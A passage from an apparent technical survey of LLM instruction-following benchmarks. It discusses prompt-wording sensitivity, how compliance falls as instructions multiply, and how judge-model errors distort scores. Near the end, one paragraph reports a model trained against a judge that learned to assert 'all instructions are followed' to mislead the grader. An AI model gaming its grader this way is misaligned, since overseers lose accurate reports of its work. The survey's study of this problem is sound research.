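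The variants also differ in difficulty. Writing around 450 words, for example, is harder than writing at least 400, because an answer can also be too long. The model that rewrites the tasks is instructed that a new version should typically be more challenging. So some of the fall from 95.9% to 78.4% reflects harder prompts rather than unstable behaviour. Harder variants don't weaken the case for clustering, because if GPT-5's average over all ten variants was below 95.9%, the score expected under independence would be even lower than 66%.

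Rephrasings are the cleanest test of sensitivity to wording because they leave the requirements unchanged. GPT-5 passed the original prompt and all three rephrasings in 90.4% of cases. In about another 5.5%, it passed the original but failed at least one rephrasing. Qwen3-0.6B passed the original but failed at least one rephrasing in 16.6% of cases.

### Does reliable@10 punish models too harshly?

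Two models can both pass 90% of the prompts and differ widely in reliable@10. A model that fails one of the ten variants in every case has a reliable@10 of zero, while one that fails all ten variants in a tenth of the cases has a reliable@10 of 90%. Most people would rather use the first model if they could rephrase a failed request, because another wording would nearly always work, whereas some requests would never work with the second.

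A user normally sends only one version of a request, so their chance of success is the average pass rate over the variants. GPT-5's reliable@10 score of 78.4% does not measure that chance. Reliable@10 is more relevant to a company that puts a changing number into the same template, or that has many customers who ask for the same thing in different words, if even one failure would be a serious problem.

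The choice of ten variants is also somewhat arbitrary. Dong and colleagues found that adding rephrasings lowered the score steadily up to about 16 variants, so a result is comparable only with others that use the same $k$ and the same variants. Reporting how many variants a model passed in each case would be more informative, because it would distinguish cases with one failure from those with ten.

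Another question is how much of the drop has anything to do with changes to the prompt. Dong and colleagues ran four models ten times on each original prompt and calculated pass^10, which requires a pass in all ten runs:

| Model | Original, one run (%) | Original, all ten runs (%) | All ten variants (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0 | 53.0 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2 | 67.0 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6 | 71.0 | 58.8 |
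| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1 | 85.6 | 71.0 |

Repeating the same prompt produced a drop 52% to 58% as large as the drop across ten variants for the three Qwen models, and 31% as large for Llama-3.3-70B. A company could therefore see many inconsistent results even if every customer used identical words.

These percentages don't exactly separate the effect of randomness from the effect of wording. The repeated runs used a temperature of 1, so the model chose its words partly at random. The other two columns used greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable next token, so repeating a prompt should give nearly the same output. But changing the wording changes the output, and on a borderline request the effect can be much like another random draw. Some failures on the variants may therefore mean only that the model was never certain to pass the original prompt.

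### Ways to make models more consistent

The simplest remedy would be to predict which prompts a model will fail and reword them in advance. Dong and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and measured the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a prompt the model followed gets a higher score than one it didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The models' own stated confidence reached only 0.549 and 0.518, and the likelihood that a model assigned to the prompt's text was no more useful. A small classifier that used the model's internal state at the end of the prompt reached about 0.76, but it would still misjudge many prompts.

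Training helped when the training data was similar enough to the test prompts. Finetuning Qwen2.5-7B on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, slightly lowered its reliable@10. Finetuning on about 6,600 new variants of IFEval prompts raised it from 34.8% to above 45%. The researchers removed only exact matches with the test prompts, so the training data still contained very similar requests. The gain shows that a company could train a model to handle variations of requests the company already knows about, but it is little evidence of how the model would handle unfamiliar ones.

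More reasoning usually helped as well, especially for GPT-5-mini, but Qwen3-32B became less reliable.

The most effective remedy was *rejection sampling*. The model generates $n$ responses to each prompt at a temperature of 1, and a selector picks one that follows the instructions. A case passes if, for each of its ten variants, at least one of the $n$ responses passes. With three responses per prompt, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B beat Llama-3.3-70B's single-response score of 71.0%. The gains levelled off at around 12 responses.

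Rejection sampling, like retrying after malformed JSON, works well on borderline prompts and poorly on prompts that a model nearly always fails. This may be why the gains level off. If each try has an independent 1% chance of passing, the chance of at least one pass in 12 tries is only about 11%.

The method depends on a selector, which Dong and colleagues assumed was available. They suggested that a language model could extract the format requirements from a prompt and short programs could then check the responses. That is realistic for word counts and JSON, though a selector that extracts the wrong limit would choose the wrong response. They warn that the method may be difficult to use in areas without a suitable selector. The selector should also check more than the format, for the same reason that a training reward should.

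A full run of IFEval++ already requires ten times as many responses as IFEval, and trying each prompt three times raises that to 30 times as many. In normal use, the number of responses can be much lower if the software checks each one as it arrives and stops at the first that passes.

### When reasoning changes which prompts pass

A steady average can also hide changes when the prompts stay the same but the model's settings change. Earlier work had suggested that reasoning often makes instruction following worse. In *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025), 13 of 14 models scored lower on IFEval when told to reason step by step before answering. Llama-3-8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%. But telling the models to reason added text to the prompt, which could itself affect the results.

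Senthil Kumar avoided this problem by using the switch for thinking that is built into the Qwen3 and Hunyuan models. His average changes were small, but they were the difference between two much larger movements:

| Model | Thinking off (%) | Thinking on (%) | Fail to pass (% of prompts) | Pass to fail (% of prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.48 | 58.96 | 8.3 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.01 | 70.61 | 5.5 | 7.9 |
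| Qwen3-8B | 75.05 | 73.75 | 5.2 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.52 | 75.97 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.16 | 73.94 | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| Hunyuan-7B | 63.40 | 63.40 | 11.8 | 11.6 |

With thinking on, Qwen3-14B's score fell by only three prompts out of 541, but about 26 prompts began to pass and about 29 stopped passing. Almost a quarter of Hunyuan-7B's results changed, but its score stayed the same. A company that looked only at the total score would conclude that turning on thinking had changed nothing, even though some of its customers' requests had stopped working.

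It isn't clear how much of this switching is due to thinking, because Senthil Kumar doesn't report how many prompts switch when the same model runs twice in the same mode. He used greedy decoding, which should keep that number low, although Balachandran and colleagues found that some models gave different results on repeated runs even at temperature zero. Senthil Kumar also repeated the Qwen3 comparison with two other random seeds, and the average effect of thinking kept the same direction for every model and varied by at most 0.55 points. But an average can stay the same while many prompts switch in both directions.

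Dong and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how many prompts switch between pass and fail after any small change. Qwen3-8B passed 87.6% of the original prompts, and it passed both the original and one rephrasing for 83.4%. So about 4% of prompts went from pass to fail after a rewording. If a similar share went from fail to pass, about 8% switched, compared with 11.6% when Senthil Kumar turned thinking on. Much of the switching Senthil Kumar saw could therefore come from borderline prompts, where almost any change would alter the result.

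That comparison is only approximate, because the two studies got different scores from the same model. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B scored 87.6% in one and 73.75% in the other, although both used greedy decoding and strict prompt-level scores. The 49 prompts that Dong and colleagues revised can account for at most 9 of the 14 points. Some other difference in settings must explain the rest, which is larger than any effect of reasoning in the Qwen3 results.

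However, noise can't easily explain why two model families show the same split between kinds of instruction. With thinking on, the four Hunyuan models gained 10.6 to 20.1 points on instructions that need counting or coordination, such as total word counts and letter frequencies. They lost 5.3 to 9.6 points on instructions that need exact form, such as avoiding commas and ending with a set phrase.

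Much of the loss on exact form seems to come from longer answers, which have more places for a mistake. When Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of Qwen3 answers of similar length, the loss shrank from 8.5 points to about 2. This comparison leaves out the pairs where thinking changed the length most, so it doesn't prove that length caused the difference.

Even when thinking helps on average, a model can plan sensibly and still fail to follow the instruction. Asked for two poems totaling at least 300 words, Qwen3-1.7B planned 150 words for each and ended its answer with a stated total of 300, but the checker counted 247. Qwen3-4B was asked to write an employee evaluation form using the letter "i" fewer than six times. It checked its planned headings letter by letter, made several mistakes, and ended with a total of five, but the answer contained 69.

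## Many instructions at once in Constraint Saturation Evaluation

IFEval's prompts contain at most three instructions, but a company's standing prompt can contain many more. Suppose a model obeys each of $k$ instructions with probability $p$, and failing one doesn't change its chance of failing another. The probability that it obeys all of them is then

$$P = p^k$$

| Chance of obeying each instruction | 1 instruction | 5 | 10 | 20 |
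|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

A model that obeys 95% of instructions would get only about one prompt in three entirely right if each prompt contained 20 instructions. To get nine prompts in ten entirely right, it would have to obey 99.5% of the instructions.

This product rule assumes that failures are independent and that $p$ stays the same as instructions are added. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) reports data on both assumptions. Its test, Constraint Saturation Evaluation, uses prompts that each contain 1 to 12 instructions, drawn from 36 kinds and placed in random order. For example, a model might have to write exactly three paragraphs about renewable energy without using the letter "e", and start each new sentence with the last word of the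 previous one.

Programs check every instruction. Another program rejects sets of instructions that no text could satisfy, such as one that requires three numbers in figures and also forbids digits. It rejected about 98% of random sets of 12 instructions. Fifteen models answered just over 4,000 satisfiable prompts, which gave 314,108 checks.

### Two rates and two rankings

| Model | Instruction-level rate (rank) | Prompt-level rate (rank) | Instructions at which the prompt-level rate drops below 50% |
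|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.8% (1) | 64.2% (1) | 7 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 67.0% (2) | 49.6% (2) | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.1% (11) | 39.4% (3) | 4 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 55.6% (4) | 31.6% (4) | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.6% (3) | 24.1% (5) | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.4% (14) | 22.4% (7) | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.4% (6) | 12.4% (12) | 2 |

Llama 3.1 405B followed nearly half of all instructions but followed every instruction in only one prompt in eight. Twelve of the 15 models dropped below 50% with three instructions or fewer.

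A 50% success rate is also a low standard. With six instructions per prompt, GPT-5.5 followed 85.8% of the instructions, so it can't have followed all six in more than 85.8% of the prompts. Vasileva puts the model's limit at about six instructions in a passage about 90% success, but that limit can't be right if success means following every instruction in a prompt.

Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks third by the share of prompts in which it followed every instruction but eleventh by the share of individual instructions it followed, partly because prompts with many instructions count for more in the instruction-level rate. It did better than Flash-Lite on prompts with one to three instructions, where a model has a fair chance of following them all. Flash-Lite did better on prompts with four or more, which supply most of the checks. On prompts with 12 instructions, Flash-Lite followed 42.4% of the instructions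 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 17.9%.

Adding instructions also made each one harder to follow. GPT-5.5 obeyed 98.4% of instructions that came alone, 80.2% in sets of eight and 53.0% in sets of 12. Averaged over all models, the instruction-level rate with $k$ instructions was close to

$$72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

Vasileva fitted this curve to prompts with up to eight instructions, and it predicted the rates for nine to 12 instructions with an average error of 0.2 points. The rates generally fell most for instructions that a model must keep track of throughout the answer. Models linked each sentence to the next by a shared word in 86% of prompts where that was the only instruction, but in only 30% of all prompts. For avoiding a forbidden word, the rates were 98% and 90%.

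### Are the failures independent?

Vasileva argues that failures on different instructions are nearly independent, so whole prompts fail because small risks add up, not because instructions interfere with each other. Across the 601 pairs of instructions she analyzed, the average correlation between failures was only 0.067. The highest correlations, around 0.5, were for pairs that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, a missing sentence breaks both an exact sentence count and an instruction to spell a word with the first letters of the sentences.

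The pooled results don't fit this explanation well. With eight instructions, the 15 models together obeyed 40.7% of them. If failures were independent, the prompt-level rate would be

$$0.407^8 \approx 0.0008$$

or 0.08%. The observed rate was 5.7%, about 75 times as high.

Much of the discrepancy comes from averaging very different models. If one model follows every instruction and another follows none, their pooled instruction-level rate is 50%. The product rule would then give a prompt-level rate of 0.4% for eight instructions, even though half the outputs are perfect. The effect is smaller here. Applying the product rule to each of the 15 models separately and then averaging gives 1.5%. Three quarters of that comes from GPT-5.5, which would pass 17% of these prompts by the same rule.

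Differences between instructions don't have the same effect. Each prompt goes to a single model but usually mixes easy and hard instructions, and random mixing doesn't raise the average prompt-level rate. The rate would rise only if easy instructions tended to appear together, which may have happened to some extent because the compatibility program rejected about 82% of random sets of eight instructions.

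Weak correlations also add up, since eight instructions form 28 pairs. If every pair had a correlation of 0.067 within each model, the expected average would be about 2.7% instead of 1.5%. (This uses the beta-binomial distribution, in which the chance of success varies from prompt to prompt.)

Outputs that failed as a whole probably account for much of the rest. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the satisfiable prompts they failed, and a refusal breaks most instructions at once. Gemini 3.1 Pro often didn't mark its answer properly, but according to Vasileva it tended to pass everything when it did. Its instructions therefore mostly passed or failed together rather than independently. Her correlations don't show such cases because she took the median across models for each pair.

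She also compared the prompt-level rates with the rates predicted by assuming independence, and found that the actual rates were 26 points higher for prompts with a single instruction. That gap should be zero, because independence only matters when there are at least two instructions. The prediction seems to use each instruction's average over prompts of all sizes, which is lower than its rate when it appears alone. The comparison therefore doesn't separate dependence between failures from the fall in $p$.

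A check on single models avoids both problems. The appendix lists each model's instruction-level rate for every number of instructions. With six instructions, GPT-5.5's rate was 85.8%, so independence predicts a prompt-level rate of 0.858⁶, or 40%. The actual rate was at least 50%, since it first dropped below that with seven instructions. The same calculation correctly predicts this breaking point, where the prompt-level rate first drops below 50%, for 12 of the 15 models. The prediction is too low for the three models with the highest prompt-level rates: six instead of seven for GPT-5.5, four instead of six for Claude 4.7 Opus, and three instead of four for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The check is coarse because most of the other models break at two or three instructions, but independence clearly underestimates the strongest models.

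### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the missing answers

DeepSeek V4 Pro's two rates are both 22.4%. This can be a coincidence, because prompts contain different numbers of instructions. Equal rates would show that each output obeyed either everything or nothing only if every prompt had the same number. For example, a model that obeys the only instruction in one prompt and four of the nine in another scores 50% on both measures, because it fully obeys one of two prompts and follows five of ten instructions. DeepSeek's results look similar. It obeyed 80.8% of instructions that came alone and about 12% of those in sets of eight or more.

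That steep fall is at least partly due to how the test collected answers. Models had to put the answer between two tags, and nearly all had a limit of 4,096 tokens for their whole output. Only 73% of DeepSeek's outputs had the tags. When the tags were missing, the checker read the entire output, including any reasoning. A model that avoided the letter "e" in its answer would then fail if its reasoning contained an "e".

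Missing tags can't fully explain DeepSeek's low rate. Even if all the untagged outputs failed every check, its rate on the remaining 73% would be only about 31%. The token limit also mattered. When Vasileva raised it in a later experiment, DeepSeek's breaking point moved from three instructions to five. Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second when its limit went from 4,096 tokens to 16,384, and its published score uses the higher limit. The ranking therefore compares models that had different amounts of room to reason.

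An audit also found errors in the checkers. One misread the JSON in logic puzzles, and correcting it would raise DeepSeek's rate on them from 15% to 59%. Vasileva fixed this error and rescored the outputs before the final analysis. She did not fix a known fault in the checker for putting items in order, which rejected correct answers if their layout was unexpected. Such answers made up about 27% of the sampled near-misses.

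### The product rule with easier instructions

Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, got results much closer to the product rule. Their test, ManyIFEval, combines 216 writing tasks with one to ten compatible instructions of 15 kinds from IFEval. The same tasks appear with every number of instructions, so a change in the score can't come from a change in the tasks. These are some of their results, with the product rule applied to the instruction-level rate for ten:

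| Model | Instruction-level rate, one instruction | Instruction-level rate, ten | Prompt-level rate by the product rule, ten | Prompt-level rate observed, ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 100% | 98% | 82% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 93% | 48% | 48% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96% | 92% | 43% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 85% | 20% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95% | 75% | 6% | 2% |

These models are old, but their results still show that independence is a good approximation within a single model that gives complete answers to compatible instructions. The table also shows that a model's score with one instruction is a poor guide to its score with ten. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B were a point apart with one instruction, but with ten, GPT-4o got about ten times as many prompts right.

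When given a single instruction, GPT-4o always succeeded at adding a title or avoiding commas, but it wrote a set number of sentences only 73% of the time and used a letter a set number of times only 62% of the time. Across six models, multiplying such rates to predict the prompt-level rate for ten instructions produced an average error of 34 points. The single-instruction rates were too high because they came from prompts with no other instructions. Using rates from prompts with ten instructions reduced the error to 2 points, but measuring those rates requires running the same ten-instruction test whose result they are meant to predict.

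Harada and colleagues therefore also fitted a logistic regression that uses only the number of instructions, $n$:

$$\log\frac{P(n)}{1-P(n)} = a + bn$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ for each model. With data on up to nine instructions, predictions for ten were off by an average of 3 points. The average error rose to 9 points with data on up to seven instructions and 15 with data on up to five. About 500 prompts were enough for a stable fit. A company could use this method to estimate results for combinations it hasn't tested, but it should be wary of extrapolating from five instructions to ten.

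Their second test, StyleMBPP, has a clear exception to the product rule. It asks for short programs that follow up to six style instructions. There are only six in total, so every six-instruction prompt contains the same ones. On those prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed 80% of the instructions, which by the product rule would give a prompt-level rate of 26%, but the actual rate was 1%. It kept lines under 80 characters 97% of the time when that was the only instruction, but 2% of the time with the other five. A model that nearly always breaks one instruction will fail nearly every prompt that contains it, even if its average is high.

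### Up to 160 rules

Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, combined up to 20 of 22 instructions at random without removing contradictions, arguing that real prompts contain them too. As the number of instructions rose from one to 20, the share of instructions followed fell from about 96% to 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20% for GPT-5-mini.

Some of that fall was unavoidable. Fifteen of the 231 possible pairs of instructions contradict each other, such as "at most 50 words" and "at least 150 words". At most 18 of the 22 instructions can be followed together, so no output can satisfy every instruction in a prompt with 20, and a perfect model would score 90% at best. The score also depends on which of the conflicting instructions a model follows. JSON output rules out nine of the other instructions, so a model that obeys the JSON instruction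 may have to break several others. In one prompt with eight instructions, GPT-5-mini failed four because it produced valid JSON.

Anand and Chattaraj also found conflicts between instructions that are compatible in principle. About 12% of the satisfiable pairs failed together more often than their separate rates would predict. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always followed the instructions to write exactly five bullet points and to include a section of assumptions when given each alone, but it never followed both together. Vasileva concluded instead that choosing which instructions to combine wouldn't help, because she found almost no negative correlations, which she takes as a sign that a pair is easier to follow together. But she has less evidence on each pair, because with four instructions drawn from 36, a given pair appears in fewer than one prompt in 100. Anand and Chattaraj tested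 every pair directly, so their result is the better guide for someone writing a prompt.

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tested five models with up to 160 rules, such as required words, forbidden words and paragraph counts. By 80 rules, none of the models gave a perfect response. This result is less bad than it sounds, because by the product rule, a model that obeyed 94% of 80 rules would give a perfect response less than once in 100 tries. With so many rules, the prompt-level rate can't distinguish a model that misses five from one that misses 50.

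### Why the breaking point moves

All five studies found that models obey less reliably as the number of instructions grows. Their breaking points are very different:

| Study | Instructions | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasileva | 36 kinds, compatible, many of them hard | Obeying all | GPT-5.5 drops below 50% at 7 |
| Harada and colleagues | 15 kinds from IFEval, compatible | Obeying all | GPT-4o drops below 50% at 6, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 10 |
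| Anand and Chattaraj | 22 kinds, some contradictory | Share obeyed | Claude Sonnet 4.6 obeys 60% at 20 |
| Eliav | Simple rules about words and layout | Obeying all | No perfect responses by 80 |
| Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity* | Identical word replacements | Share of correct replacements | GPT-4o mini stays at 95% up to 37 or 38 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet lasts until ten instructions in Harada and colleagues' test, while the newer Claude 4.6 Opus lasts only until three in Vasileva's, partly because the instructions differ in difficulty. Vasileva aimed for instructions that models follow 20% to 80% of the time when given alone, while Harada and colleagues removed those with very low success rates. Results also depend on the task. With 20 instructions, GPT-5-mini followed 20% on requests for advice but 44% on programming problems.

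Kutomanov argues that the number of instructions can't measure load when the instructions differ so much. He used only one kind, a rule to replace one word with another in a meaningless text, and counted each replacement separately. GPT-4o mini's capacity of 37 or 38 rules means that 95% of its replacements were correct, not that the whole text was. If errors were independent, a text with 50 replacements would be entirely correct only 8% of the time. Even with only one kind of rule, the capacity fell to 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing.

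Seven is therefore not a general limit of GPT-5.5. Vasileva notes that a ceiling of five or six instructions is close to estimates of human working memory, though she doesn't claim a shared mechanism. Since easier instructions move the ceiling, the resemblance is probably a coincidence.

### Which remedies helped

Asking models to plan first made no consistent difference. Vasileva tested three models, comparing prompts that asked for a plan with prompts of the same length that didn't. With the request for a plan, GPT-5.5's breaking point dropped from eight instructions to seven.

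More built-in reasoning helped in ManyIFEval. With ten instructions, o3-mini's prompt-level rate rose from 53% at its low reasoning setting to 64% at medium and 78% at high. But reasoning did not guarantee success on other tasks. With all six style instructions in StyleMBPP, o3-mini scored 37% at its high setting, compared with 68% for GPT-4o.

In Vasileva's experiments, self-correction and repeated attempts each moved the breaking point by one or two instructions at most. When models checked and revised their own output, the prompt-level rate rose by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but did not rise for Claude 4.7 Opus. Allowing five attempts and having a program accept any that passed raised the rate by at most 22 to 24 points for the three models she tried. If the attempts had been independent of one another, the rate would have risen by 51 to 54 points. The texts were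 nearly always different, but the models kept making the same mistakes, much as failures in IFEval++ clustered in the same cases.

Rewriting the prompt helped weaker models. Anand and Chattaraj had Claude Sonnet 4.6 turn each set of instructions into a numbered checklist, merge those that overlapped and state which takes priority in a conflict. For sets of eight to 20, the instruction-level rate rose by 11.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no clear change. Reordering the instructions or padding the prompt barely helped the two weaker models, so the gain seems to come from the rewriting. Even so, GPT-5-mini followed only 32% of the instructions in sets of 20. Anand and Chattaraj didn't compare the rewritten prompts with prompts written by a skilled person, which might have worked as well.

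The position of the instructions can matter, but the effect varies by model. Eliav found that moving 160 rules between the system prompt and the user's message helped two models, hurt two and made no difference to the fifth. None of the four formats he tried, including bullet lists and tables, was best for all models. In long conversations, repeating the instructions may be more useful. Kutomanov describes MMMT-IF, a test with dialogues of up to 20 turns, where repeating all the instructions at the end raised the share obeyed by an average of 22.3 points.

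A developer can also give the model fewer instructions by having software enforce some requirements, such as valid JSON, while the model writes or afterwards. By the product rule, a model that obeys 95% of instructions follows all of them in 60% of prompts with ten instructions and 77% of prompts with five. The real gain could be larger, because the model would probably also follow each remaining instruction more reliably.

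## AGENTIF, long agent prompts and graders that make mistakes

Unlike Vasileva's random combinations of instructions, the prompts in *AGENTIF* come from working *agents*, systems in which a language model uses tools such as web search to carry out a task. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025) collected the system prompts of 50 agents, 40 from GitHub (including the coding assistant Cursor) and ten from industrial use. GPT-4o wrote about 20 user requests for each agent, and people rewrote them to match real use. The resulting 707 prompts average 11.9 instructions and 1,723 words, compared with fewer than 50 words for the average IFEval prompt. The longest has 15,630 words.

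One prompt is for a coding agent. The user wants the latest information about Taylor Swift, and the model must write code that finds it with a search function. The code and its comments must go between two tags, the model may call the function at most once, and it must save files in a particular folder if it outputs links to them. The model must also copy the format of a sample answer in the prompt.

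Qi and colleagues sort instructions in two ways, by what they concern and by how the prompt presents them:

| Sorted by | Kind | Example | Highest success rate of any model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Format | Put the code between two tags | 66.1 |
| Subject | Meaning | Use language that children understand | 62.5 |
| Subject | Tools | Call the search function at most once | 45.7 |
| Presentation | Stated plainly | Answer in Chinese | 59.8 |
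| Presentation | Conditional | Save files in a set folder if the output links to them | 41.5 |
| Presentation | Shown by example | Copy the format of the sample answer | 87.0 |

When AGENTIF came out in May 2025, o1-mini had the highest instruction-level rate of the 15 models, at 59.8%. QwQ-32B had the highest prompt-level rate, at 27.2%, a lead of only two prompts over o1-mini. The AgentIF Team's leaderboard still listed only the original 15 models in March 2026, so it doesn't show what current models can do.

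The product rule would give o1-mini a prompt-level rate of about 0.2% (0.598 to the 12th power), but the actual rate was 26.9%. One likely reason is that the number of instructions that apply varies widely between prompts. The models got almost no prompts longer than 6,000 words entirely right.

Models did worst on conditional instructions and on rules for using tools, both of which are common in agents. To find out why conditional instructions failed, Qi and colleagues removed the condition from those that four models had broken and reran the prompts. In more than 30% of cases the model then followed the instruction, and the researchers conclude that it had misjudged whether the condition applied. The true share of failures caused by such misjudgments may be lower, because small changes in wording alone can change a result, as IFEval++ showed. With tools, the main errors were using a forbidden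 tool and leaving out a required one. Reasoning models left out required tools more often, perhaps because they relied on their internal knowledge.

### Programs, a judge model, or both

A short program can't decide whether an answer uses language that children understand. AGENTIF therefore assigns one of three methods to each instruction:

- A program checks simple features, such as whether a keyword appears.
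- A judge model, GPT-4o, answers a yes-or-no question about the output.
- The judge finds the relevant passage and a program checks it. If an abstract must have at least 100 words, for example, the judge extracts the abstract and the program counts.

For conditional instructions, the checker first decides whether the condition holds and skips the instruction if it doesn't. A mistake at this step changes which instructions count towards the score.

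GPT-4o also chose the method for each instruction and wrote the program or the question. People then reviewed all of them. This review can catch a badly worded question, but it doesn't measure how often the judge answers a good question correctly. GPT-4o was one of the 15 models tested, so it graded some of its own outputs.

### What judge errors do to a score

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. Let $\alpha$ be the share of good outputs that it wrongly fails and $\beta$ the share of bad outputs that it wrongly passes. If the true success rate is $r$, the rate that the judge reports is on average

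$$q = (1-\alpha)\,r + \beta\,(1-r)$$

With both error rates at 3% and a true rate of 98%, the reported rate is 0.97 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.02 = 0.951. The model fails 2% of the time but seems to fail almost 5% of the time. Solving for $r$ gives the correction:

$$r = \frac{q-\beta}{1-\alpha-\beta}$$

Here that is (0.9512 − 0.03)/0.94, or 0.98. *Noisy but Valid* (2026), which develops a statistical test for models graded by imperfect judges, applies the same relation to failures. If a developer allows a true failure rate of up to 2%, this judge should report a failure rate of no more than 4.88%.

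The effect is worst for very reliable models:

| True rate (%) | Rate the judge reports (%) | Share of reported failures that are false alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 87.6 | 22 |
| 98 | 95.1 | 60 |
| 99 | 96.1 | 75 |
| 99.9 | 96.9 | 97 |
| 100 | 97.0 | 100 |

If a grader wrongly fails 3% of correct outputs, even a perfect model scores only 97%. A model that fails once in 100 outputs and one that fails once in 1,000 score less than a point apart, and nearly all of the better model's reported failures are false alarms. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes this problem at MagicSchool, an education company that runs 21 judge-based checks on its AI product. Real failures became so rare that, even at a rate of 1%, false alarms far outnumbered them and overwhelmed the people reviewing the results.

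The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which come from a sample that people have labelled. Suppose the sample contains 200 good outputs and the judge wrongly fails six of them. The estimate of $\alpha$ is then 3%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 1.4% to 6.4%. If the judge reports a pass rate of 95.1% and $\beta$ is exactly 3%, the true rate could be anything from about 96.3% to 100%. Running the judge on a million more outputs wouldn't narrow that range, because the uncertainty comes from the estimate of $\alpha$. Estimating $\alpha$ to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 112,000 labelled good outputs.

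In this situation, if the labelled outputs are a random sample of the model's own work, using the judge can give a worse estimate than counting the failures among those outputs. With a true pass rate of 98% and a judge that errs 3% of the time in each direction, the corrected score has a standard error about 30% larger than that of the simple count. A judge is much more useful when failures are common, or when its error rates are well below the model's failure rate.

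Grading errors also add up when a prompt has many instructions. If a judge wrongly fails each satisfied instruction 3% of the time, independently, an output that satisfies all 12 instructions in a prompt passes only 69% of the time. With 40 instructions, it passes 30% of the time. AGENTIF's prompt-level rates may therefore be somewhat too low for the longest prompts, although programs check some of the instructions and wrong passes raise the rates.

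Judge errors distort comparisons between models less than they distort individual scores. If the judge has the same error rates for two models, it multiplies the gap between their scores by $1-\alpha-\beta$, which shrinks the gap but doesn't reverse their order. But a judge may wrongly fail one model's good outputs more often because of their style, and a false-alarm rate two points higher is enough to create a gap of about two points between equally good models.

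### AdvancedIF and its expert-written criteria

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) relies more on people. The team, mostly at Meta, released 1,645 prompts in November 2025. Experts hired through a contractor, Surge, wrote every prompt and, for each one, up to 20 yes-or-no criteria for the final response. The same person wrote a prompt and its criteria so that the criteria would match the prompt's intended meaning, and other people reviewed them in several rounds.

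For example, one user asks for a list of five to eight hikes in the Ozarks, ordered by how long they take. One of the seven criteria is that each trail name must be in a bold, italic and underlined header. AdvancedIF shows a response that has the names in bold only and meets the other six criteria. The benchmark would count this response as a failure, because it gives credit only when a response meets every criterion.

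The judge, o3-mini, grades each criterion separately. He et al. compared its decisions with human experts' decisions on a held-out set of responses and report an F1 score of 0.723. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) with recall (the share of real cases that the judge flags), and a perfect score is 1. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.515 as a judge, and 0.728 after training on expert decisions.

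An F1 of 0.723 clearly leaves many errors, but it isn't enough to calculate $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so nobody can correct AdvancedIF's scores with it. These are the scores of some leading models at the time, with reasoning on:

| Model | One complex request (%) | Instructions from earlier turns (%) | System prompt (%) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.9 | 73.9 | 72.8 | 77.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4 | 73.3 | 67.3 | 74.7 |
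| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.5 | 67.1 | 59.5 | 68.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75.9 | 61.8 | 53.8 | 63.8 |

GPT-5 passed 86.9% of the prompts in the first column, which average 7.44 criteria each. If o3-mini, the judge, had wrongly failed 3% of satisfied criteria, a model that met every criterion would have passed only about 80% of those prompts. Unless its wrong failures cluster in a few responses, o3-mini probably wrongly fails less than about 2% of satisfied criteria. Its main weakness may then be missing real failures, in which case the scores in the table are too high.

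The experts kept a prompt only if a model's response to it broke an instruction, so AdvancedIF is deliberately harder than ordinary use and its scores are lower. GPT-5's score of 77.9% therefore doesn't mean that it failed about one in five requests from real users.

Judges also create a problem for training. When He and colleagues used a judge's decisions as the reward, the model learned to add claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, which sometimes misled the judge. The researchers added two criteria to every prompt, one against such claims and one against cut-off responses, and report that this solved the problem in their experiments.

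Goldstein and colleagues tested models from 2026 on LIFT-Bench, in which models write a document on a given topic. Programs check some of the requirements, and another model, Gemma-4-31b, judges those about content. Kimi K3 had the highest average score, 0.90, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 0.84. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 when each instruction applied to one section of an outline, but 0.71 when the instructions applied to the whole document. Gemma-4-31b had an F1 of 0.73 against human labels, similar to o3-mini's, so small gaps between models carry little weight.

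### How often newer judges are wrong

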